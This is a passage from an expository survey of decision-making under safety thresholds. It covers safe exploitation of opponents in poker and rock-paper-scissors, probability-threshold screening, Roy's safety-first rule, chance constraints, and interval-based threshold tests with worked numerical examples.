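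Safe exploitation also requires a particular kind of mistake from the opponent. It is possible when the opponent's strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's, a mistake Ganzfried and Sandholm call a *gift*. Playing column 3 is a gift, but always playing column 2 is not, even though the agent could get 3 a round by answering with row 2. The agent's only equilibrium strategy is the 1/4 mix, and column 2 is a best response to it, so the agent earns no credit. Without column 3, the agent could not safely exploit any opponent, however predictable.

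In poker, a hand shows how the opponent played the cards it held, but not how it would have played other cards. The agent therefore assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that did not arise, and counts only the mistakes it has seen.

### How well the credit rule works in poker

Jeary and Turrini tested three ways of spending credit, adapted from Ganzfried and Sandholm's, on a tiny poker game with four bet sizes. They repeated each 1,000-hand match 40,000 times. They used the same types of opponent as Ganzfried and Sandholm, including one that plays at random for 100 hands and then a best response to the agent for the other 900. The agent moves first, which is a disadvantage, so its guarantee is a loss of 0.056 a hand. The table gives the agent's average winnings per hand.

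| Agent's method | Random opponent | Random, then best response | Near-equilibrium opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploitation | 0.239 | −0.018 | −0.056 |
| Save credit for the final hands | 0.321 | −0.029 | −0.056 |
| Play the full best reply once credit covers it | 0.445 | −0.007 | −0.055 |
| Use available credit in every hand | 0.583 | 0.002 | −0.056 |

Using the credit in every hand more than doubled the winnings against the random opponent and did not measurably worsen results against the near-equilibrium one. Against the opponent that changed its play, saving the credit was worse than not exploiting at all, presumably because that opponent was no longer weak by the time the agent used it. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm's original version of this method had performed poorly in the same way.

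In large games, an agent can usually compute only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. This makes the method usable but can weaken the guarantee. When they gave the agent a strategy designed for a game with a single bet size, its guarantee fell from −0.056 to −0.297 a hand.

### Allowing some loss below the guarantee

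In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. To exploit that opponent, the agent has to risk falling below its guarantee.

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy *ε-safe* if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the guarantee. With a fixed ε, a clever opponent could take that amount in every round, so they vary it. The allowance starts at β, the gap between the guarantee and the lowest payoff in the game, which means that the agent may play anything in the first round. After each round, it changes by u − v, as Ganzfried and Sandholm's credit does, but the agent also receives a small new allowance, β/2 for the second round, β/3 for the third and so on. Over T rounds, the expected total can therefore fall short of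 the guarantee by at most

β(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1, so the limit over 1,000 games is about 7.5 points. As play continues, the average loss per game shrinks towards zero, but the possible total loss keeps growing slowly. Under the credit rule, the agent never has an expected shortfall, but it cannot test a suspicion until the opponent has made a gift.

McCracken and Bowling tried their rule on 24 rock-paper-scissors programs from an early programming competition. With it, 15 of them scored significantly higher and none significantly lower. One program's loss to the strongest entrant fell from 519 points a match to 14, while it still beat weak opponents by about as much as before. In the competition, a purely cautious player, which chose its moves at random as the guarantee requires, finished only 20th out of 25.

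*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies when a learning agent can keep its total shortfall against a chosen safe strategy below a constant, however long the game lasts, while its average shortfall against every other fixed strategy tends to zero.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, return to a fixed allowance per hand. Their program compares how often the opponent takes each action with how often an equilibrium player would, and treats a difference as real only when the statistical evidence is strong. It then builds a cautious model of the opponent and looks for a strategy that does well against a player who sometimes follows the model and otherwise plays freely. Before using this strategy, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds the allowance. A mistaken model can therefore reduce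 the program's gains but cannot make it exceed the allowance. By contrast, *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* offers protection that depends on the model. The agent's expected payoff exceeds the guarantee with high probability because the opponent's true strategy is probably among those the model allows.

In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, Li and Huang's program gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited until it had enough evidence to exploit the opponent fully. Mixing the equilibrium strategy with a best reply to the model exposed the agent to a loss of 2.04 chips a hand, 13.6 times the allowance of 0.15. Li and Huang's program stayed within the allowance in all 36,000 hands that they audited. This mainly shows that the software works as designed, since the program's check rules out violations by construction. The check also has to search the whole game, so it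 is feasible only for small games. Losses within the allowance can still add up, and a perfect opponent could take 120 chips over 800 hands.

In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini study games that are not purely competitive. Their agent sets a similar safety margin and combines it with its confidence in its prediction of the opponent.

### Learning about the opponent within the limit

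All these methods need good information about the opponent, which can be hard to collect. In poker, for example, a player who folds does not show its cards. Guo (2026) points out in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that this can badly mislead an agent that learns only from hands in which it sees the cards. If every call leads to a showdown and every fold hides the cards, the agent will conclude that the opponent never folds, and more data will only make it more confident.

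In Guo's solution, the agent plays some hands so that any of them the opponent doesn't fold goes to a showdown. It can then work out how often the opponent folds a card by comparing how often the card is dealt with how often it is shown. For example, if the opponent is dealt a strong card in 50 per cent of all hands but shows one in only 40 per cent of all hands, it must have folded one in the other 10 per cent, so it folds strong cards one time in five.

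These exploratory hands are subject to the same limit as the rest of the agent's play, which is a set amount below its original guarantee. For each such amount, Guo calculates how often the agent can reach an informative situation. The first units of permitted loss yield at least as much information as later ones, and the agent cannot reach some situations without accepting some loss. In a million-hand test against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, this exploration raised the gain the agent could certify from 0.485 to 0.692. The agent learns under the assumption that the opponent's strategy stays fixed. If the strategy changes, the agent may lose the extra gain, but the limit on its expected loss still holds.

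## Setting a value threshold and a probability threshold

A limit on expected loss protects an agent's average result, which suits a match of a thousand hands. An agent who decides only once may care more about the probability of an unacceptable result. Screening limits that probability directly. The agent first drops every option whose total probability of falling below the value threshold r exceeds the probability threshold s, then ranks the rest by expected utility.

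Danielson gives an example in which this changes the choice:

| | Values | Probabilities | Expected utility | Probability of a value below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.20, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.4775 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.5325 | 0.10 |

With r = 0.10 and s = 0.05, the agent rejects option 2 and chooses option 1, giving up 0.055 of expected utility. If r were 0.25 instead, each option would have a 0.35 probability of an unacceptable value, and the agent would have to reject both.

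Danielson also describes the test as a comparison with a gamble that yields the best value, 1, with probability 1 − s and the worst value, 0, with probability s. An option that passes is at least as likely as this gamble to reach r.

Screening therefore respects *first-order stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if, for every value, it is at least as likely to yield that value or more, and for some values it is more likely to. The dominant option then has no greater probability of falling below r, so the agent never drops it while keeping the other. Danielson reports that Malmnäs, an early advocate of adding thresholds to expected utility, found that some rules meant to replace expected utility fail this requirement.

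### Why the probabilities have to be added up

The simplest rule that Ekenberg and colleagues describe applies the limit to each consequence separately. Under this rule, someone could get a dangerous option approved by dividing a disastrous consequence into several less probable ones. Suppose that the limit is 0.15 and that a factory design has a 0.24 probability of a disastrous explosion. The design fails. But if the analyst lists the explosion by cause, as faulty wiring, a gas leak or lightning, each with a probability of 0.08, the design passes, although the total probability of an explosion is still 0.24.

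Ekenberg and colleagues define the full test over every possible set of an option's consequences. But they point out that the agent only needs to check the set containing all the bad consequences, because leaving any of them out cannot raise the total. With ten bad consequences, the agent therefore checks one set instead of 1,023.

Adding up the probabilities does not help if the analyst makes the opposite mistake and merges consequences that differ in value. Suppose an option has a 0.30 probability of storm damage, with an average value of 0.15. With r = 0.10 and s = 0.05, the option passes. But the entry may combine a 0.20 probability of minor damage, worth 0.20, with a 0.10 probability of severe damage, worth 0.05. If the analyst lists these separately, the option fails. Both lists give the same expected utility, so an analyst who prepared the figures only for an expected-utility calculation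 may not have noticed that merging the entries hid the severe damage. Before screening, the analyst should therefore split any consequence whose possible values lie on both sides of r.

### Safety first

Investors have used related rules since the 1950s. In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed the *safety-first* rule, which tells an investor to choose the portfolio with the smallest probability of a return below some disaster level, d. The investor then has to estimate that probability, and *Risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability* explains that Roy did this by applying Chebyshev's inequality.

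The inequality needs only the average return, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the returns spread around their average. For any distribution, the probability of a result at least k standard deviations from the average is at most 1/k². The disaster level lies (μ − d)/σ standard deviations below the average, so

P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

An investor who wants to make this upper limit as small as possible chooses the portfolio with the highest (μ − d)/σ.

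Suppose an investor defines disaster as a loss of 10 per cent. One portfolio has an average return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 6 per cent, and another has an average return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 12 per cent. The disaster level is 3 standard deviations below the average for the first portfolio and about 1.8 below for the second. The upper limits on the probability of disaster are 0.11 for the first and 0.30 for the second, so the investor chooses the first.

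*A Comment on "Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion"* points out that Roy's result does not require returns to follow the normal distribution or any other particular distribution. But because the limit holds for every distribution, it is usually far above the true probability of disaster. If the returns in the example were normally distributed, the true probabilities would be about 0.001 and 0.03. To guarantee s = 0.01 by Chebyshev's inequality, an agent would need a disaster level ten standard deviations below the average, while 2.3 would be enough with normal returns. The inequality is therefore more useful for ranking portfolios than for testing them against a fixed s, unless the agent is willing to reject many that are safe enough.

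Minimising the probability of disaster can also make an investor too cautious. If a savings account is certain to pay more than the disaster level, an investor following this rule has no reason to take even the smallest risk of disaster for a much higher return. Lester Telser's version from the mid-1950s avoids this by setting a ceiling on the probability of disaster and choosing the portfolio with the highest expected return that stays under it. This is the same procedure as screening, except that it ranks options by money instead of utility. Banks use a similar constraint when they set a *value-at-risk* limit, which caps the loss that a portfolio may exceed with some small probability. Jansen et al. (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, observe that choosing a portfolio under such a limit is essentially the problem that a later type of safety-first investor faces.

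Abraham Charnes and William Cooper applied the idea to planning problems in general. In their *chance constraints*, a requirement must hold with a probability of at least 1 − s. This is useful when the options are quantities, because the agent cannot test infinitely many options one by one. Suppose that a supplier must decide how much heating oil to stock, and that demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10. The requirement is

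P(demand ≤ stock) ≥ 0.99

The supplier can replace this with an ordinary inequality, stock ≥ 100 + 2.33 × 10 (about 123 tonnes), and look for the cheapest plan that satisfies it.

### Should it matter how bad the breach is?

A limit s on the probability of falling below r does not reflect how far below r a consequence falls. Suppose r is 0.20 and two options each have a 0.05 probability of falling below it. When that happens, the first option yields 0.19 and the second yields 0.00. Any s that admits the first option also admits the second.

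Other measures distinguish between the two options. One is the average value in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which is 0.19 for the first option and 0.00 for the second. Another multiplies each shortfall below r by its probability, which gives 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for the first option and 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 for the second. *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* traces this second approach to work in the 1970s that followed Roy's rule.

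Jansen et al. suggest that it may be better to treat all returns below the survival threshold as equally risky. This is reasonable if r marks the point where the agent goes bankrupt and has nothing more to lose. It is less reasonable if r is a round number in a company's guidelines, or if someone else bears the rest of the loss. A bank's owners may lose the same amount whether it fails with small debts or enormous ones, but its depositors lose more when the debts are larger.

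The size of a breach still matters after screening, because the agent counts values below r when ranking the remaining options. But it matters little when the breach is improbable. In the example, reducing the value from 0.19 to 0.00 lowers expected utility by only 0.0095.

### Where the two numbers come from

The clearest basis for r is a point of ruin. A firm with reserves of $4 million cannot survive a larger loss, so it can set r at the value of losing that amount. It could also set r at the value of losing a licence or missing a loan payment.

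Defining r by such an event is safer than picking a number from 0 to 1, because the scale depends on which options the agent is considering. Take option A from the opening example, which yields 0.00 in state 3 and fails with r = 0.20 and s = 0.01. Suppose the agent adds an option whose worst consequence has a value of −0.25 on the old scale. If the analyst rescales the values so that this new worst consequence is 0, the old 0.00 becomes 0.20. If r remains at 0.20, option A now passes, although nothing about it has changed. An agent who had defined r as the value of insolvency would have rescaled it to 0.36 along with the other values, and option A would still fail.

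In other cases the agent takes the thresholds from a law, a contract or an agreement among the people affected. Ekenberg and colleagues compare their constraints to an acceptable level of risk. For example, a regulator might allow a dam if its probability of flooding the town below is at most one in ten thousand a year. The agent then has to check that its own figures refer to the same event and period, since a limit for one year differs from a limit for the dam's whole life.

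Public decisions may also need a limit on how unevenly the risk falls. Ekenberg and colleagues compare a group of 1,000 people in which two face an extremely high probability of death and the others face none with a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that kills everyone in the group. The two situations may have about the same expected utility, but many people would find the first unfair, particularly if the whole group shares the benefits. A constraint can reflect this objection. In their example, the agent rejects an option if a risk with a probability above 0.9 falls on fewer than 100 people.

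If there is no obvious point of ruin and no official limit, an analyst can ask the agent to help set the thresholds. Danielson's method translates verbal judgements into ranges of values, so if the agent describes an event as "undesirable", the analyst proposes a range for that word. The top of the range is a natural place for r. To find s, the analyst could offer the agent a safe option and a risky one, and raise the probability of disaster in the risky one until the agent refuses it. The analyst should repeat the question with a larger prize. If the agent now accepts a higher probability of disaster, the agent was weighing the danger against the prize, as someone who maximises expected utility would, rather than applying a fixed limit.

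Answers to such questions can also be unreliable. Ekenberg and colleagues cite a finding that most people cannot tell apart probabilities between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. People probably find it no easier to tell 0.001 from 0.002.

An agent may also doubt that a single pair of thresholds is enough. A consequence just below r is barely worse than one just above it, yet the rule limits the probability of only the first. Ekenberg and colleagues therefore allow the tolerated probability to vary with the value. For example, they require a consequence worth x or less to have a probability below x + 0.3, for any x up to 0.7. The limit is then 0.30 for a consequence worth 0 and 0.40 for one worth 0.1 or less. These limits are much too high for real disasters, but the agent can choose a stricter curve.

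The opening example can be tested against a curve with three steps. The example has three states, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Option A yields 1.00, 0.60 and 0.00 in these states, B yields 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, and C always yields 0.60.

| Limit on the probability of a value below | Limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
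| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Option A fails the first limit and C fails the third, so the agent chooses B. The third limit rules out an option that is safe but certain to be mediocre, which the first limit would allow. With a curve, an agent can therefore require both a good chance of a decent result and a small chance of a terrible one, but must justify six numbers instead of two.

### How much the choice depends on the thresholds

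In the opening example, with r at 0.20, an agent who sets s at 0.01 chooses B and an agent who sets it at 0.10 chooses A. Neither figure is obviously unreasonable, so it helps to work out the choice for every combination of thresholds:

| Value threshold r | s below 0.05 | s from 0.05 to just under 0.30 | s of 0.30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.30 | B | A | A |
| Above 0.30, up to 0.60 | C | A | A |
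| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | none passes | B | A |
| Above 0.80, up to 1.00 | none passes | none passes | A |

The choice changes at only a few values of s. An agent with r = 0.20 only needs to decide whether a one in twenty chance of the worst result is tolerable, knowing that B has 0.04 less expected utility than A. This is much easier than choosing an exact s. The agent doesn't need to choose between s = 0.01 and s = 0.04, for example, because both lead to B.

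However, very small changes in the estimates can change the choice near those points. If s is 0.05 and the analyst raises the probability of state 3 from 0.050 to 0.051 and lowers the probability of state 1 by the same amount, the agent switches from A to B. An agent with only rough estimates needs to test intervals of probabilities and values instead of single figures.

### When every option fails

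Suppose that the agent sets r at 0.70 and s at 0.01. All three options fail. The agent should first look for a new option, perhaps by buying insurance, delaying the decision or trying the project on a smaller scale. Doing nothing is not automatically a way out, because it is also an option and may fail the same test. (Choosing by lottery between a failing option and a safe one can bring the total probability under s, but this is a questionable way to pass.)

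If the agent still has to choose among A, B and C, there are several ways to relax the rule, and they don't lead to the same choice:

| How the agent relaxes the rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise s until an option passes (probability of a value below 0.70) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.00 | B |
| Lower r until an option passes (highest r it can meet) | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | C |
| Make the average shortfall below 0.70 as small as possible | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | B |
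| Drop the thresholds and use expected utility | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.60 | A |

Raising s until an option passes amounts to Roy's safety-first rule, because the first option to pass is the one with the smallest probability of an unacceptable result. Lowering r amounts to maximin in this example, because every state has a probability above 0.01, so the agent cannot disregard any of them.

The best method depends on why the agent chose the thresholds. A firm that goes bankrupt below r gains nothing by lowering r, so it should accept a higher s and choose B. If r was only a target, the agent has more reason to lower it. Ekenberg and colleagues add that an agent in this position might prefer a very bad consequence to a slightly better one that is much more probable. This is an argument for using a curve, which lets the agent weigh the two differences against each other.

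It is better to choose the fallback at the same time as the thresholds, because an agent who decides how to relax the rule only after seeing the figures can justify any of the three options.

### Do people pay attention to thresholds?

Agents will find thresholds easier to set if they already think in terms of them. Several experiments suggest that people do, at least for the threshold between gains and losses.

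In *It is Whether You Win or Lose*, Payne (2005) asked people to improve a gamble with five equally likely results: winning $100, winning $50, breaking even, losing $25 and losing $50. They chose which result to add money to. Adding $30, for example, raises the expected winnings by $6 whichever result it is added to. Someone who maximises expected utility and dislikes risk would add it to the worst result, turning a $50 loss into a $20 loss. Adding it to the $25 loss turns that loss into a gain and halves the overall probability of losing, from 0.4 to 0.2. Payne's 375 respondents were most sensitive to changes that made a gain more likely or a loss less likely. In a second study, with 151 respondents, people cared about reducing the probability of a loss even when this lowered the expected value.

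Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, tested the same tendency with simpler gambles. In the first experiment, 141 participants each made three choices between two options with four equally likely results, in euros:

| | First option | Second option | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of loss 25% or 75% | −45, 0.50, 1, 52 | −40, −1, −0.50, 56 | 68.8% |
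| Probability of loss 75% for both | −45, −1, −0.50, 52 | −40, −2, −6, 56 | 41.8% |
| Probability of loss 25% for both | −45, 2, 6, 52 | −40, 0.50, 1, 56 | 51.1% |

The second option always has the higher expected value, by €1.50 in the first row and about €0.63 in the other two. The first option was most popular in the first row, where choosing it meant giving up the most expected money. This is strong evidence that the probability of loss influenced the choice.

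The effect also appeared when people made repeated decisions. Another 74 participants each saw only one of two similar gambles and decided over 25 rounds how much of their money to invest in it. In the last ten rounds, those with the gamble that rarely lost invested 67.8 per cent on average, compared with 38.5 per cent for those whose gamble often lost a little but had a higher average return. Part of this difference may be due to poor arithmetic. When Zeisberger later asked what investing everything in every round would bring, the median answers were 24.5 francs for the first gamble (the correct figure was 22.0) and 23.0 francs for the second (the correct figure was 29.9). When Zeisberger repeated the experiment with graphs and stated the expected return, the difference shrank, to 61.2 per cent against 40.9 per cent.

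Zeisberger notes that Diecidue and colleagues found no such aversion in 2015 when they asked people what certain amount they valued as much as a gamble. Even the positive results do not show that people screen options. The popular option in the first row still has a 25 per cent chance of losing €45, so anyone who strictly limited the probability of loss to 5 per cent would have rejected both options. Participants seem to have given the probability of loss extra weight without treating any level of it as unacceptable. They also gave up expected money to avoid losses of €1 or less, which are far from ruinous. Their behaviour explains why a threshold at zero feels natural, but it is a poor guide to where a careful agent should set r.

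The psychologist Lola Lopes gave thresholds a more explicit role in her theory of risky choice. *Between Hope and Fear* distinguishes two factors. One is the balance between *security* and *potential*, or how much attention a person gives to the worst results compared with the best. The other is an *aspiration level*, a result the person hopes to reach. The aspiration level corresponds to r, although it may lie far above anything unacceptable. "Security" in her sense is a matter of emphasis and has no fixed limit. In 1999, *The role of aspiration level in risky choice*, by Lopes and Gregg Oden, compared this theory with cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological model of such choices. Zeisberger counts their experiments as implicit evidence that people dislike a high probability of loss. He also cautions that many studies of this kind used complicated gambles. A choice between two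 options with five results each involves 20 numbers, and people may count the losses because that is an easy shortcut.

An experiment by Schneider, in *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, varied the aspiration level directly. The 89 participants stated their preferences among six lotteries, first with nothing at stake. In another condition, they received $2 if three of their preferred lotteries paid an average of at least $80. In a third, only the two participants with the largest winnings received prizes, of $15 and $5. Slightly more than half became more cautious when they had to reach $80 and sought more risk when they competed for the two prizes. Expected utility would also recommend this, since the prizes depended only on reaching the target or finishing in the top two. The other participants did not change their preferences.

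## Testing the thresholds when probabilities and values are intervals

An agent who knows only that an option has a probability of disaster between 0.005 and 0.08 cannot tell whether the option meets a limit of 0.01. If the agent picked one figure from the interval, that choice would determine whether the option passes. Danielson, Ekenberg and their colleagues in Stockholm instead keep the whole interval and check whether the option passes for all, some or none of the figures in it.

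### From statements to constraints

Ekenberg and Danielson, in *Handling Imprecise Information in Risk Management*, criticise two existing methods that risk managers used to avoid exact figures. One sorts incidents by frequency in powers of ten, such as once in 300 years, once in 30 years and once in 3 years. The other, a Swedish model, grades probability and damage from 1 to 3 and adds the two grades. Five of the nine combinations fall at the middle risk level, and the model doesn't rank them. Both scales are too coarse for testing a threshold. If the limit is one failure in 50 years, a rating of "once in 30 years" doesn't show whether the limit is met, because it could mean anything from about once in 10 years to about once in 100.

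In the method that Ekenberg and Danielson propose, the agent can mix words, intervals and comparisons, and an analyst translates each statement into a constraint. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of a fire and a flood, and v₁ and v₂ their values:

| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The probability of a fire is between 5% and 60% | 0.05 ≤ p₁ ≤ 0.60 |
| A fire is more probable than a flood | p₁ ≥ p₂ |
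| A fire is more probable than a flood by at least 0.05 | p₁ − p₂ ≥ 0.05 |
| A fire is about as probable as a flood | −k ≤ p₁ − p₂ ≤ k, for some small k |
| A fire is no worse than a flood | v₁ ≥ v₂ |

All of these are *linear constraints*, because they contain only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. ("More probable than" strictly means p₁ > p₂, but the programs use ≥, which is easier to compute with and makes almost no difference.)

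The word "probable" has no fixed numerical translation. Ekenberg and Danielson illustrate it with the interval from 0.50 to 0.90, and Ekenberg and colleagues with the interval from 0.05 to 0.60. Both papers leave the choice to the agent, and the earlier one suggests trying several translations to see whether the result changes. Words are least useful for rare disasters. If "improbable" covers anything up to 0.05, calling a disaster improbable does not show that its probability is within a limit of 0.01.

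A *decision frame* consists of the options, their consequences, and all the constraints on probabilities and on values. The probability constraints always include the requirement that each option's probabilities sum to 1. Ekenberg and colleagues call this an information frame.

Before testing an option, the analyst has to check that the agent's statements can all be true together. Suppose that an agent gives three mutually exclusive consequences probabilities of at least 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. These add up to at least 1.1, which is impossible. *Foundations of Computational Decision Analysis* (Danielson, 2023) explains how to find such conflicts by linear programming. The method allows any constraint to be violated and finds the smallest possible total violation. If that total is 0, the statements are consistent. In the example it is 0.1, so the agent has to revise at least one statement.

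Even consistent statements can include figures that cannot occur. In an example from Danielson's thesis, an option has three consequences, with probabilities of 0.10 to 0.60, 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.40. The last two add up to between 0.50 and 0.80, so the first must lie between 0.20 and 0.50. The program shows the agent this narrower interval. An agent who thinks the first probability could be 0.60 then knows that at least one of the other two intervals is wrong.

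### Possible and necessary violation

An *assignment* gives a single number to each probability and each value in the decision frame, and it is *consistent* if it satisfies all the constraints. An option *possibly violates* the thresholds if it breaks them under at least one consistent assignment, and *necessarily violates* them if it breaks them under every consistent assignment.

Ekenberg and colleagues illustrate possible violation with a company considering expensive protective equipment. The managers reject any strategy with a consequence that could be worth less than 0.45 and could have a probability above 0.65. They estimate that one consequence of installing the equipment has a value between 0.40 and 0.60 and a probability between 0.20 and 0.70. Since the value could be 0.40 and the probability 0.70, the strategy fails. The violation is possible but not necessary, because a value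 of 0.60 and a probability of 0.20 also fit the estimates.

If the managers raise the lower limit of the value by 0.05, to 0.45, the strategy passes, because the consequence can no longer be worth less than the threshold. The strategy also passes if they instead lower the upper limit of the probability by 0.05. The managers therefore know to investigate whether the value could really be as low as 0.40 and whether the probability could be as high as 0.70.

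After the first change, the lowest possible value equals the threshold, so the result depends on how the rule treats ties, and definitions in the literature differ on this. In Danielson's thesis, an option violates security level s for value threshold r if its probability of yielding r or more is at most 1 − s. An option with exactly the tolerated probability of an unacceptable result would then fail. But this definition is a special case of a more general one with an additional condition, which Danielson leaves out in a footnote to simplify the presentation. With that condition restored, the option fails only if its probability of yielding r or more is strictly below 1 − s, which agrees with the rule that an option passes if P(value < r) ≤ s.

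The other kind of tie occurs when a value is exactly r. Danielson, Ekenberg and colleagues, in *The DecideIT Decision Tool*, give a formula that counts such a value as unacceptable. The protective equipment would still fail by that formula after the managers raised the lower limit to 0.45. Ties are common because people state thresholds and intervals in round numbers, so the agent should decide how to treat ties before looking at the options.

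### Finding the highest probability of an unacceptable result

To find out whether a violation is possible, the agent first lists the consequences whose value may fall below r. The agent then looks for the highest total probability that these consequences can have together:

maximise the sum of pₖ over all consequences k whose lowest possible value is below r,

subject to all the constraints on probabilities

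If the maximum is above s, the option possibly violates the thresholds.

The following made-up figures describe a factory site, with r = 0.20 and s = 0.01.

| Consequence | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.002 to 0.007 |
| Flood | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Strike | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Normal operation | 0.80 to 1.00 | the rest |

A fire or a flood could be worth less than 0.20, but a strike could not. The highest total probability of a fire or a flood is 0.007 + 0.005 = 0.012, so the site fails. Now suppose the agent also knows that a fire is at least 0.005 more probable than a flood. The probability of a fire is at most 0.007, so the probability of a flood is at most 0.002. The highest total falls to 0.009 and the site passes, although the intervals in the table have not changed.

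Comparisons between values can help in the same way. In one of Ekenberg and colleagues' examples, an option has two consequences. The agent gives a lower limit of 0.1 for the value of only one of them, but states that the other is at least as good. Both values must therefore be at least 0.1, so the option passes with a value threshold of 0.1.

Simply adding up the upper limits of the probabilities can give a total that is too high. An option in Danielson's thesis has these consequences:

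| Consequence | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 to 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

With r = 0.60, consequences 2 and 3 could both be unacceptable, and their upper probability limits add up to 0.70. But consequence 1 has a probability of at least 0.40, which leaves at most 0.60 for the other two. An analyst can spot this by hand when there are only a few consequences, but dozens of consequences and comparisons require a linear program.

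To test for necessary violation, the agent lists only the consequences whose *highest* possible value is below r and finds their *lowest* total probability. At the factory site, only a flood is certain to be unacceptable, and its probability could be as low as 0.001. The site therefore does not necessarily violate the thresholds, with or without the comparison between fires and floods.

As with exact figures, the agent can test for possible violation with the full list alone, because no smaller group of consequences can be more probable. This shortcut assumes that all the consequences on the list can be unacceptable at the same time, which is true if the agent states only intervals and comparisons of the kinds in the first table. For example, if a fire is no worse than a flood, giving the flood its lowest value also lets the fire's value go as low as it can. Danielson proves in his book that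 the values within an option can all reach their upper limits together, and the same reasoning works for the lower limits.

But it fails when the agent's information is about an average. Suppose a fire and a flood each have a probability of 0.008, and the agent is sure only that their values average at least 0.25. Either value could be 0.10, but the other would then have to be at least 0.40. At most one of them can fall below 0.20, so the maximum probability of a value below 0.20 is 0.008, and the option passes with s = 0.01. An analyst who puts both on the list adds their probabilities, gets 0.016, and wrongly rejects the option.

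The test is quick to compute because it adds up probabilities without multiplying them by values. To find the range of an option's expected utility, a program has to multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values, which is harder in general. Danielson shows that linear programming is still enough if the agent does not compare the values of different options.

### The general risk constraint

A single pair of thresholds cannot express every condition an agent may want to set. Ekenberg and colleagues therefore define a *risk constraint* as a function that maps conditions on values (sets of value assignments) to conditions on probabilities (sets of probability assignments). A decision frame violates the constraint if, for at least one pair of conditions, the agent's statements guarantee neither condition.

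In their first example, the condition on values is that a given consequence is worth at least 0.1, and the condition on probabilities is that its probability is at most 0.3. The agent has stated that the consequence's value is at most 0.2 and its probability is between 0.1 and 0.5. A value of 0 and a probability of 0.4 fit these statements but fail both conditions, so the frame violates the constraint. This is the ordinary test for a single consequence in different notation.

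The general form becomes useful when a condition involves several consequences. In another example, the agent accepts a bad consequence if the option also offers a very good one. The condition on values is that the first consequence is worth more than 0.1 or the second is worth more than 0.8. No assignment of probabilities can satisfy the condition on probabilities, so the agent's statements must guarantee the condition on values. The agent has stated that the first consequence is worth at most 0.2 and the second at least 0.9. The option therefore passes, even though the first consequence could be worth 0. Few agents are likely to want this exact rule, because it ignores how probable the good consequence is. The stated probabilities allow a 0.7 probability of the bad consequence and only a 0.3 probability of the good one.

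The general form also makes it easy to write the wrong condition, and two of Ekenberg and colleagues' own examples contain mistakes. One is meant to limit the total probability of two bad consequences to 0.6. As written, it requires the agent to guarantee either that *both* consequences are worth at least 0.1 or that their total probability is at most 0.6. An option with a 0.1 probability of a consequence worth 0 and a 0.9 probability of a consequence worth 1 fails, because one value is below 0.1 and the two probabilities sum to 1. Yet the probability of a bad result is only 0.1. The first part should require only that *at least one* of the two consequences is worth 0.1 or more, with a separate limit for each consequence alone.

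The other mistake is in a rule that a better consequence must be more probable than a worse one. The inequality between the probabilities is reversed, so the option that Ekenberg and colleagues present as a violation passes under their definition. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but they suggest that an agent should test a complicated constraint on a few options with obvious answers before relying on it.

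### Shrinking the intervals

Many options will violate the thresholds for some probabilities and values in the intervals but not for all of them. The agent needs to know whether a violation depends on extreme figures that hardly anyone believes. Ekenberg and colleagues consider the ends of an interval less reliable than the middle, because people deliberately state wide intervals. They criticise Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility, for relying on those ends. Their own test for possible violation is open to the same objection.

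Their answer is *contraction*, which means shrinking all the intervals step by step towards a central point. If an interval runs from a to b and its central point is k, a contraction of π, between 0 and 1, changes it to

a + π(k − a) to b − π(b − k)

At 0 per cent the agent uses the original intervals. At 100 per cent each interval has shrunk to a single number, so the agent applies the test for exact numbers.

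Take option A from the opening example again. It is unacceptable only in state 3, where it yields 0.00. Suppose that the agent now knows only that state 3 has a probability between 0.005 and 0.08. With s = 0.01, A possibly violates the thresholds, but a probability of 0.005 would be within the limit. The midpoint of the interval is 0.0425, so after a contraction of π the lower limit is

0.005 + 0.0375π

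This exceeds 0.01 when π is above 0.133. The violation is therefore necessary whenever the interval has shrunk by more than about 13 per cent. The agent could keep A only by relying on figures very near the lower end of the interval.

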